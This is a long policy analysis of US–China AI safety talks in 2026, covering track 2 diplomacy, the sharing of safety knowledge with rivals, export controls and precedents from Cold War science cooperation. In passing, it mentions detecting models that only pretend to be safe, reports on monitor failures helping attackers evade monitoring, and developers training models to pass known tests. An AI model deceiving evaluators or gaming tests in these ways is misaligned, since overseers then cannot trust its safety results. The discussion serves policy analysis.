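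The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent set out what the November talks should cover. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

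The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three different ways in that interview: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"; and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

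These would have very different effects. Armed forces already use automatic systems to shoot down incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow. The first version could require a human to be involved each time such a system fires, while the third would probably leave these systems alone and restrict only the start of an invasion or a large bombing campaign. Either country is very unlikely to start one of those without a human decision, so the third version would change very little. The effects would also depend on what counts as being "involved", since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation may not be in control of the decision.

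China has not publicly confirmed any of the versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. His remarks are compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

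The presidents also disagreed in public. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Before the Washington summit, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed.

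The talks are largely consistent with the Trump administration's position, since it objects mainly to international bodies and binding rules, and a dialogue between two governments involves neither. China is more comfortable with international bodies, especially ones it leads. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The bilateral talks may be the only official setting both governments currently accept.

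By early December, there was no public sign that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" had held its November session as a separate meeting. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the presidents' conversation may have replaced the session. If the conversation replaced it, specialists have not yet had a chance to use the dialogue to compare testing methods, the most technical item on Bessent's list.

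### Where the 2024 nuclear statement came from

The 2024 Lima statement is the clearest result of the talks so far, and the one Track 2 has the strongest claim to credit for. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre until 2020 and then joined Track 2 discussions of military AI, told NPR that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

Several facts support this. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for five years by then, and some of them had held senior posts and could still get officials to listen. Official contacts on nuclear weapons were poor, and China had closed the usual channel in July 2024 by suspending arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the White House's top China official during part of this period, has confirmed that the Biden administration used Track 2 to test ideas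 on another military question.

But the United States didn't need Track 2 to arrive at its half of the statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it had already promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so China could have taken the idea from that appeal rather than from Track 2.

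Other official channels were open. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went to Beijing in August 2024 and met both Xi and a senior Chinese general. Biden was about to leave office and wanted a last meeting to produce a result. Both sides gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, which required no inspections, and neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

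In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar sentence in Lima. The Track 2 discussions had been going on for years before both events, so they can't by themselves explain why China held back in September and agreed in November. China may have disliked other parts of the Seoul document, or preferred to make the commitment to the United States alone. A meeting of the two presidents seems to have mattered more at the end than the Track 2 discussions did.

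Shanahan's claim is therefore probably too strong if "only possible" is meant literally. But it is quite plausible that years of discussion showed the Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trick to learn how their nuclear command works, and gave them time to say so at home. To confirm even this weaker claim, historians would need either a Track 2 paper with wording close to the final sentence or an official who remembers using such a paper. So far, the public evidence is the word of someone who took part in the unofficial discussions.

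The sentence has led to little since. The two governments held no further official talks on AI before Biden left office, and it is unclear whether the Shenzhen understanding builds on the 2024 statement or started afresh.

### How formal the process is

The September texts are the closest thing the AI dialogue has to a mandate. They give a subject and the month of the next meeting, but do not name the members, divide the subject into tasks, set a duration or specify who should receive the results.

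The two governments have been more precise about trade than about AI. Through a Board of Trade agreed at the same series of summits, they have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The board began operating in the week of the Washington summit. The published texts on the AI dialogue contain nothing as easy to check as a tariff cut, so they give no way to tell whether the dialogue has succeeded.

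CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the Washington summit mainly for the working groups it established. However, neither government has announced an AI expert group that could compare testing methods or agree on what counts as an incident.

In practice, the negotiators in the AI talks appear to report to the two presidents through Bessent and He. This short chain may explain how the incident channel went from an American proposal to a presidential agreement in less than a week. But it depends on two men whose main business is trade. If Bessent left office, or a tariff dispute ended the talks between them, it is not obvious who else would run the AI dialogue. The presidents may also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce when they next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so AI will again compete for their attention.

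The visible links between the tracks are also people. Bessent gave the November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the Track 2 organiser that Beran is due to lead. The organisers of unofficial talks heard the official agenda from the official in charge, which is close to what a multi-track process should arrange, although nobody was obliged to respond to the speech.

Bengio also links the tracks. He signed the scientists' statements, leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and spoke to the UN Security Council the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Probably few people have heard the arguments in so many settings. But no rule requires the American or Chinese government to consider what he passes on from one setting to another.

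No published procedure allows the Brookings–Tsinghua group to send a question to the official dialogue, or officials in that dialogue to ask the group for a joint paper, though private arrangements may exist. The United States and China have the tracks, a partly formal Track 1, and a number of well-placed individuals, but they lack the agreed links between tracks that a multi-track process requires.

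### Hopeful and sceptical readings

People who are hopeful about the talks can point to how quickly they have developed. Neither government mentioned AI in its accounts in May 2026, but by late September the two had a named AI dialogue and a planned channel. The presidents were still discussing AI in November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Wang counted three meetings and five phone calls between the two leaders by the end of September. China has called the AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

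Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a "habit of talking" before an emergency. On this view, thin first results are normal and contact is still valuable. Officials who have already discussed false alarms and testing methods should find it easier to understand a warning, even if they have signed nothing. The piece was published on the last day of the Washington summit, a few hours before the White House announced what the two sides had agreed.

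Sceptics reply that the governments have agreed to little that would restrain either. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts call substantial cooperation unlikely soon but modest steps possible. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting, despite the leaders' warmth.

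Both governments can also benefit from talks that achieve nothing. Roytburg observes that China can present itself as the responsible power on AI while asking for looser chip controls. The Trump administration can show that it is acting on a danger that increasingly worries the public, without imposing new rules on American companies. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who believes this has good reason to hold talks but little reason to reveal how American models are tested.

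So far, the evidence on results favours the sceptics. The strongest commitment that both governments have reported is still the single sentence from 2024, and the broader claim about military AI rests on a television interview. The evidence on whether the talks can last is more hopeful. The Geneva meeting led to no second one under Biden, whereas in 2026 the presidents discussed AI again within two months of the Washington meeting. But six months is a short time to judge a process meant to survive elections and crises.

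Both readings could be tested with public information. The governments could publish the date and participants of the November session, or name the offices responsible for the dialogue. They could also put the same sentence about military AI in both accounts of the Miami meeting, as they did for nuclear weapons in Lima. That would be easy if they really agreed in Shenzhen.

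## Secrecy, technology leakage and what rivals can safely discuss

Bessent wants the AI dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, but a good test for a dangerous ability also shows how to bring that ability out. A report on how a monitoring system failed could help an attacker get past it. Knowledge that makes a technology safer may also strengthen a rival or expose a weakness, so governments have to weigh these risks before their specialists can say anything useful.

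Rivals have sometimes shared sensitive technical knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons. Later devices were much more closely tied to the warhead's design. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for similar help.

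### When sharing pays

Sharing pays a state when

ΔH > p × C

where ΔH is the cut in the harm that the state expects from the shared danger, p is the probability that the knowledge leaks, and C is the cost of a leak. A leak here means that the knowledge reaches people who use it against the state that shared it, such as the rival's armed forces.

Suppose an American team has found a way to tell when a model is only pretending to be safe. The numbers here are invented. If Chinese laboratories used the method, the chance of a disastrous accident there over ten years would fall from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The accident would cost the United States $400 billion, so reducing its probability by half a percentage point is worth $2 billion. A leak of the method to the Chinese military would cost the United States $10 billion. Sharing is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability of a leak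 is below 20 per cent.

Now suppose a Chinese team has a different method, and the same figures apply in reverse. Each government knows that the probability of a leak from its own system is 10 per cent. At that probability, an exchange would give each side $2 billion in safety at an expected cost of $1 billion. But neither can see inside the other's system, and each puts the other's probability at 30 per cent. Each therefore expects leaks to cost it $3 billion, and refuses unless the method it would receive is worth more than the $1 billion shortfall. Even if only one government were this suspicious, there would be no exchange. Promises do not help much, because a government that planned to misuse the method would make the same ones.

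The two governments might do better by sharing only part of the method. The table compares the full method with an outline that omits the most sensitive details.

| What each side shares | Cut in expected harm | Cost of a leak | Net gain if p is 10% | Net gain if p is 30% | Sharing pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | $2.0 billion | $10 billion | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | 20% |
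| Outline only | $1.6 billion | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | 40% |

In this example, even the suspicious governments would exchange outlines, because the details left out account for most of the danger and little of the benefit. In practice, the dangerous parts of a body of knowledge cannot always be separated from the useful ones.

The test also does not account for the possibility that the rival would soon have found the method anyway, which would make a leak less harmful. It also leaves out the personal incentives of the officials who decide. An official who approves an exchange may lose a career if information leaks, but gets no credit if the exchange prevents an accident. This probably makes governments more cautious than they would be if they followed the test.

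### Two attempts to sort AI topics

In two papers from 2025, researchers tried to identify AI topics suitable for talks between rivals. In one, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical safety work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They answered with reasoned judgements rather than scores.

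Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification to be one of the less challenging areas. Verification checks a claim that a state has already made, such as how much computing power it used, so it need not reveal anything new. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a rival that helped design a method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

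Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also received a favourable assessment because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that governments and companies may use standards to favour their own interests.

Shared infrastructure and evaluations appeared harder to cooperate on safely. People can use a computing cluster built for safety research to train dangerous models. Evaluations often depend on elicitation, which means techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Asking a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and some developers now build it into their products. A test for bias reveals little sensitive information, but a test of hacking ability may require knowledge of a country's own vulnerabilities.

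In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked instead for existing agreement between the two countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards and company reports. Researchers read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages by type of risk or method of governance. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

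The overlap was strong on making systems reliable, telling users how they work, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a range of groups. It was moderate on topics including dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and model evaluations, and it was weak on privacy, liability and disclosure of information.

American and Chinese approaches to a topic can differ widely even when it has a moderate grade. In American documents, the concern about chemical weapons was whether a model makes them easier to build. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

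| Topic | Risk of cooperation (Bucknall and colleagues) | Existing overlap (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Lower | Not graded |
| Definitions of incidents | Lower | Not graded |
| Reliability | Not assessed separately | Strong |
| Protecting models from theft | Lower, if limited to standards | Moderate |
| Tests for bias | Lower than for most evaluations | Moderate |
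| Tests for dangerous abilities | Higher | Moderate |
| Shared computing cluster | Higher | Not graded |

The papers broadly agree that technical standards are a good place to start. They seem to disagree about tests for dangerous abilities, which Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss directly. But the positions are compatible, because officials can agree on which abilities to test for without showing each other how to test for them.

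The second paper relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for its American evidence, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The two papers are also not independent, since Saad Siddiqui helped lead both. He works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so has an interest in finding topics for talks.

More importantly, neither paper estimates how much harm an exchange would prevent, which is half of the sharing test. Some topics may be safe to discuss because they have little effect on serious risks. For example, a shared definition of reliability is unlikely to stop an engineered pathogen. A good test of whether a model can help make such a pathogen might stop one, but few things would be more sensitive to share.

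### Rules that bind the participants

Specialists can't settle these questions alone, because both countries restrict what they may share and whom they may meet. Under American export controls, a conversation can count as an export. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* defines a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. Joint papers are easier than joint tests partly because published work and most basic research are exempt.

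The rules on what can be shared can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had previously held that remote use of software was not an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos.

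Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department abolished a separate export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An American researcher who wanted a Chinese colleague to help test a closed model would need a lawyer to work out what the law allows, and the rules might change before the test began.

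The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to spending laws since 2011, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from bilateral cooperation with China unless they certify that it carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology and notify Congress in advance. The White House office would otherwise be a natural host for science talks. In 2011 it spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, and Congress's audit office ruled that this broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

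Cautious staff may go further than the law requires. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, objected that it mainly restricted bilateral meetings, not conferences open to many countries, and NASA reversed its decision.

American research-security rules apply to individual scientists as well. Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars grant holders from foreign recruitment programmes that the government considers malign.

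China also restricts what its scientists and companies can share abroad. Since 2018, when a foreign journal wants the data behind a paper based on publicly funded research, the scientists have had to give the data to their institution before publication. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them.

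### The measured effect of investigations

The best evidence on the harms of research security comes from the American investigations that began in 2018. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked universities about scientists suspected of hiding foreign ties, mostly to China. Jeffrey Mervis reported in Science in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists under scrutiny had lost their jobs.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues studied the wider effect of the inquiries by following more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the inquiries began, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners in other countries, especially when the comparison took into account the impact of their papers. Few of these scientists were under investigation themselves. The pandemic may account for part of the difference after 2019, since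 it made contact with China unusually difficult.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the Justice Department's China Initiative also hurt Chinese researchers, reducing the average quality of papers by those who had previously worked with Americans. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and scientists who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

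None of these studies measures how many leaks the investigations prevented, so they can't show whether the policy was worthwhile. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 China Initiative cases, and only 19 included charges of economic espionage. Many of the others concerned undisclosed ties. The Justice Department ended the programme in 2022, but scientists invited to a dialogue with Chinese colleagues may well remember it.

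### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on subjects chosen to limit leaks. Specialists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia discussed with Chinese counterparts how to protect nuclear material, control exports and verify a test ban. In 1998, at an institute near Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a system for guarding nuclear material. Better guarding helps both countries, because terrorists could use stolen plutonium against either. It also does not require knowledge of warhead design.

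In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report concluding that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads. The report described scientific visits and exchanges as one way China acquired technology. The laboratory programme ended. Cooperation on nuclear security resumed in the following decade through China's civilian atomic energy authority, but the weapons laboratories no longer worked together directly.

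It is unclear whether the exchanges had leaked anything important. American intelligence agencies reviewed the evidence that spring and concluded that China had drawn on espionage, contacts with scientists, publications and its own research, but they could not determine how much each had contributed. So even afterwards, officials with access to secret evidence could not estimate p. In December 1999, a group of Stanford scholars, including Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that the Cox Report contained errors and unwarranted conclusions.

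Other events that year also damaged the exchanges. The Belgrade embassy bombing happened less than three weeks before the report was released. The government prosecuted Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and kept him in solitary confinement for nine months before dropping 58 of its 59 charges. Still, the report made it very hard for any American official to defend the programme. Choosing subjects carefully had not protected it, because critics did not need to show that a leak had come from its meetings.

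The restrictions tightened in April 2025, when US law began barring most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless they have a waiver.

### Chips and copied models in late 2026

AI specialists now work in a similar atmosphere. The United States limits China's access to the chips needed to train frontier AI. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one.

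In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, that the White House had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to avoid raising tensions.

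In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. A new rule requires a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, at one data centre or a linked group. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). Bessent's Treasury is therefore asking China to discuss shared dangers while cutting off some of its computing power.

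In April, the White House joined the dispute over copying by accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

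In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusation lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

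Chinese developers clearly use American models to train their own. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated methods. How much the developers gain is less clear. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

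Some newer evidence suggests that preventing technology leakage matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better safeguards at American companies have helped delay the next large model from Z.AI, a Chinese developer. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. These details come from anonymous sources, and large models are often late for other reasons.

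The US government has not yet decided how tightly to restrict the flow of technology to China. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. At the end of November, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, promised tighter controls if officials confirm that some of the most advanced chips have reached China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group expects a policy somewhere between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

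These disputes affect both quantities on the right side of the sharing test, the probability of a leak and the harm it would do. American officials who believe that China copies whatever it can reach will assume that a leak is likely. A leak may also do the United States more harm than before, because a Chinese laboratory short of chips has more to gain from any idea that saves computing power. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold them back. Sarah Beran told NPR that such fears make AI one of the most difficult subjects for the two countries to discuss.

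Distillation also complicates joint testing, because a safety tester sends a model thousands of questions and keeps the answers, much as a company trying to copy the model would.

### Partial remedies and their limits

Organisers can ask each government's lawyers and security staff to approve a list of topics and papers in advance, so that participants know what they may discuss and can later prove that they had permission. But a cautious reviewer will strike out anything doubtful, and the most useful remarks in a meeting are often unplanned. Omissions can also reveal information. If one side refuses to discuss a particular kind of failure, the other may guess that it has had one.

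Rivals can go a little further by sharing methods without results. American and Chinese specialists could agree on a test, run it at home on their own models and keep the scores to themselves. Both countries would have a better test without revealing what their models can do. However, neither would know whether the other had run the test or acted on the results. A developer that knows the questions can also train a model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the questions private, which could reduce this problem.

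Joint trials on an open-weight model, which has no secrets to protect, are still politically possible in Washington. The Trump administration supports open-weight models, although it accuses Moonshot of copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But the most capable American models are closed, and a test that works on an open model may miss what a stronger model can do.

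A neutral host can make travel easier for people who are afraid to visit the rival country. Its scientists could also hold confidential material from both sides and report only whether the results agree. But American export controls would still apply, because they cover the technology wherever it is. An American who gives controlled information to a Chinese colleague in Singapore still needs a licence. The host may need one too. Under the November rule, a Singaporean institute would need the US government's permission before buying advanced American chips for joint tests.

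## Suspended talks, unequal delegations and missing participants

A government can cancel a meeting even if lawyers have cleared every topic and a neutral country has offered the rooms. Governments break off talks to punish conduct unrelated to the subject. They also send delegates who can't speak freely, and they leave out people who know a lot about the danger or would suffer from it.

### Which scientific ties with Russia survived

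Linkage means making talks on one subject depend on a state's conduct in another. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested it, because Western governments had to decide what to do about many joint scientific projects at once.

CERN took almost three years to end its cooperation with Russia. Its Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In June 2022 the Council decided to let the cooperation agreement expire in 2024, which the director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, described as "leaving the door ajar" (Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*). The legal form made this easy, because such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice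 (CERN, 2023), so the Council could end the agreement without breaking a treaty.

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion. Around 90 found other employers and could stay, while roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN also has to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year and equipment worth 50 million, which it can afford.

CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) near Moscow. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* reports that CERN did so because it considers JINR an international organisation. JINR has 16 member countries, but Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes. CERN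 lets existing work with JINR continue but allows no new projects or newcomers.

The Arctic Council was established by a declaration rather than a treaty, so the seven members other than Russia were able to stop attending in March 2022. They resumed some projects without Russia that summer, and in early 2024 all eight members let the working groups meet again online.

Russia remained a full partner in the ITER fusion reactor. The founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and each member builds parts that the others would need years to replace. In November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg carrying a nine-metre-wide ring-shaped magnet for the reactor.

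The International Space Station also kept operating. Russian engines and cargo ships keep it in orbit, and American solar panels supply part of the Russian section's power. Russia announced in July 2022 that it would leave after 2024, but agreed the next year to stay until 2028. Yet the European Space Agency, another partner in the station, cancelled a Mars mission with Russia in 2022, even though its rover needed a Russian lander and rocket.

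| Tie | Legal form | Cost of stopping at once | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Five-year agreement | Moderate, since others could take over the work | Ended November 2024 |
| CERN and JINR | Agreement with an international organisation | Moderate | Continues, with no new projects |
| Arctic Council | Declaration | Gaps in data, felt slowly | Halted in 2022, partly resumed |
| ITER | Treaty without expulsion | Missing parts and long delays | Continues |
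| Mars rover | Agreement between space agencies | Launch delayed to 2028 at the earliest | Ended 2022 |
| Space station | Treaty that members can leave with a year's notice | Danger to the station and its crew | Continues |

The scientific subject explains very little about which ties lasted. CERN's tie ended even though particle physics has few military uses, while the space station partnership survived despite depending on rockets closely related to missiles. Legal form helps explain why CERN treated two groups of physicists differently, but not why the station partnership lasted, since any partner could have left within a year or so. Physical interdependence explains the station better, but it wasn't enough to preserve the Mars rover partnership, because a rover, unlike a crew in orbit, can wait in storage. A tie seems most likely to last when ending it would immediately and visibly hurt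 whoever ends it. Six cases can't prove this, and ITER fits both the legal explanation and the physical one.

Countries are much less likely to maintain scientific cooperation when ending it does harm only slowly. In 2024, Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues found that leaving Russian stations out of an Arctic research network distorts its picture of the region, and that some of the distortions are as large as the changes scientists expect from warming by 2100. The risk of such harm had not kept the Arctic Council from stopping its work.

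The Royal Society and AAAS conclude that no scientific facility can rise above geopolitics. That seems right, but the partners in some facilities, such as the International Space Station, can't leave without putting people in immediate danger. Most dialogues lack this protection because cancelling a meeting hurts nobody that day. An alert channel is closer to the station in this respect. Five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Russia opened a military line to avoid accidental clashes, while Western governments were breaking off almost everything else.

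Scientists disagree about whether suspension is right. Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist, helped found a forum that wants to keep ties open. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from JINR's home town who now works in Hamburg, warns that young Russians may turn to China or to military work. Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow but accepts the break, because this is "a hot war", and expects ties to resume when it ends. Sher's argument is persuasive for particle physics, where the main loss from waiting is knowledge, but weaker for talks about the danger itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept experts at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, which requires Russian consent, and few people in Ukraine would be safer if the agency stopped dealing with Russia.

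### When only one side speaks freely

A government that keeps talks going may still control what its scientists say. In an unofficial US–China dialogue, an American professor usually gives a personal opinion, while a Chinese counterpart may have government instructions. But American officials have also used such dialogues to test ideas.

This difference harms candour on both sides. Americans who describe their failures and hear only official positions in return will eventually stop describing them. Samm Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Delegates under instructions probably benefit most from this, because a public text would have to match the official line word for word.

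The difference also changes what a listener should conclude from a remark. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other government would accept joint testing of AI models. Then a delegate from that country calls joint testing a good idea. An instructed delegate would say this 80 per cent of the time if the government were willing, and 10 per cent of the time, as a bluff, if it were not. A free scientist mostly expresses a personal view and would say it 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the government is willing is now

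0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

where a and b are the two chances of hearing the remark. This gives 77 per cent for the instructed delegate and 35 per cent for the free scientist.

For a technical fact, the result is reversed. Suppose the listener thinks the other side's standard safety test is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A free scientist would call an unreliable test unreliable 80 per cent of the time, and an instructed delegate would do so only 20 per cent of the time. Either would wrongly criticise a reliable test 10 per cent of the time.

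| What the listener believes | Before | After a free scientist | After an instructed delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is willing, after a remark in favour | 30% | 35% | 77% |
| The test is unreliable, after a remark saying so | 50% | 89% | 67% |
| The test is unreliable, after no remark | 50% | 18% | 47% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold. Americans in such a meeting learn more about the Chinese government, and the Chinese learn more about American technology. The last row may matter most for safety, because an instructed delegate's silence provides almost no reassurance.

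Serious misunderstandings arise when listeners confuse people who carry government messages with people who speak for themselves. A Chinese official who mistakes an American professor for a messenger will conclude from the professor's remark that Washington is probably willing to agree, although the remark is only weak evidence of that. If Washington then refuses, the official may suspect a trick.

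Delegates under government instructions can still be a useful audience. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most of the Soviet participants defended missile defence, as their government did. The Soviet premier was still defending it when he met President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting it. Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to this change, but the Soviet replies alone would have made the 1964 meeting seem useless.

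Organisers can reduce the confusion by asking participants to say at the start whether they carry a message from their government. They can also compare what delegates say from one meeting to the next. If several instructed delegates drop the same phrase at once, their government has probably changed its position.

### Whether talks help a rival who acts in bad faith

Sceptics argue that rivals can use talks to delay action against them, collect intelligence, or look respectable while carrying on as before. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* favours talks with China on AI but acknowledges that recent engagement has "yielded little other than frustration".

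The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for the sceptics. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments complained privately and negotiated visits, which began in January 1991. Their Soviet hosts had prepared cover stories and hidden equipment, and parts of the programme continued during the talks. In 1992 Moscow was still negotiating over access, and foreign inspectors never entered the military's own laboratories.

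Soviet officials gained time from the talks, but they also lost secrets and one of their best scientists. At a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly that people there were working with smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured American sites in return. Ken Alibek, a senior member of the team, saw no sign of a weapons programme, but later wrote that his superiors wanted a report saying there was one. He defected the next year and told the Americans far more than the inspectors had learned.

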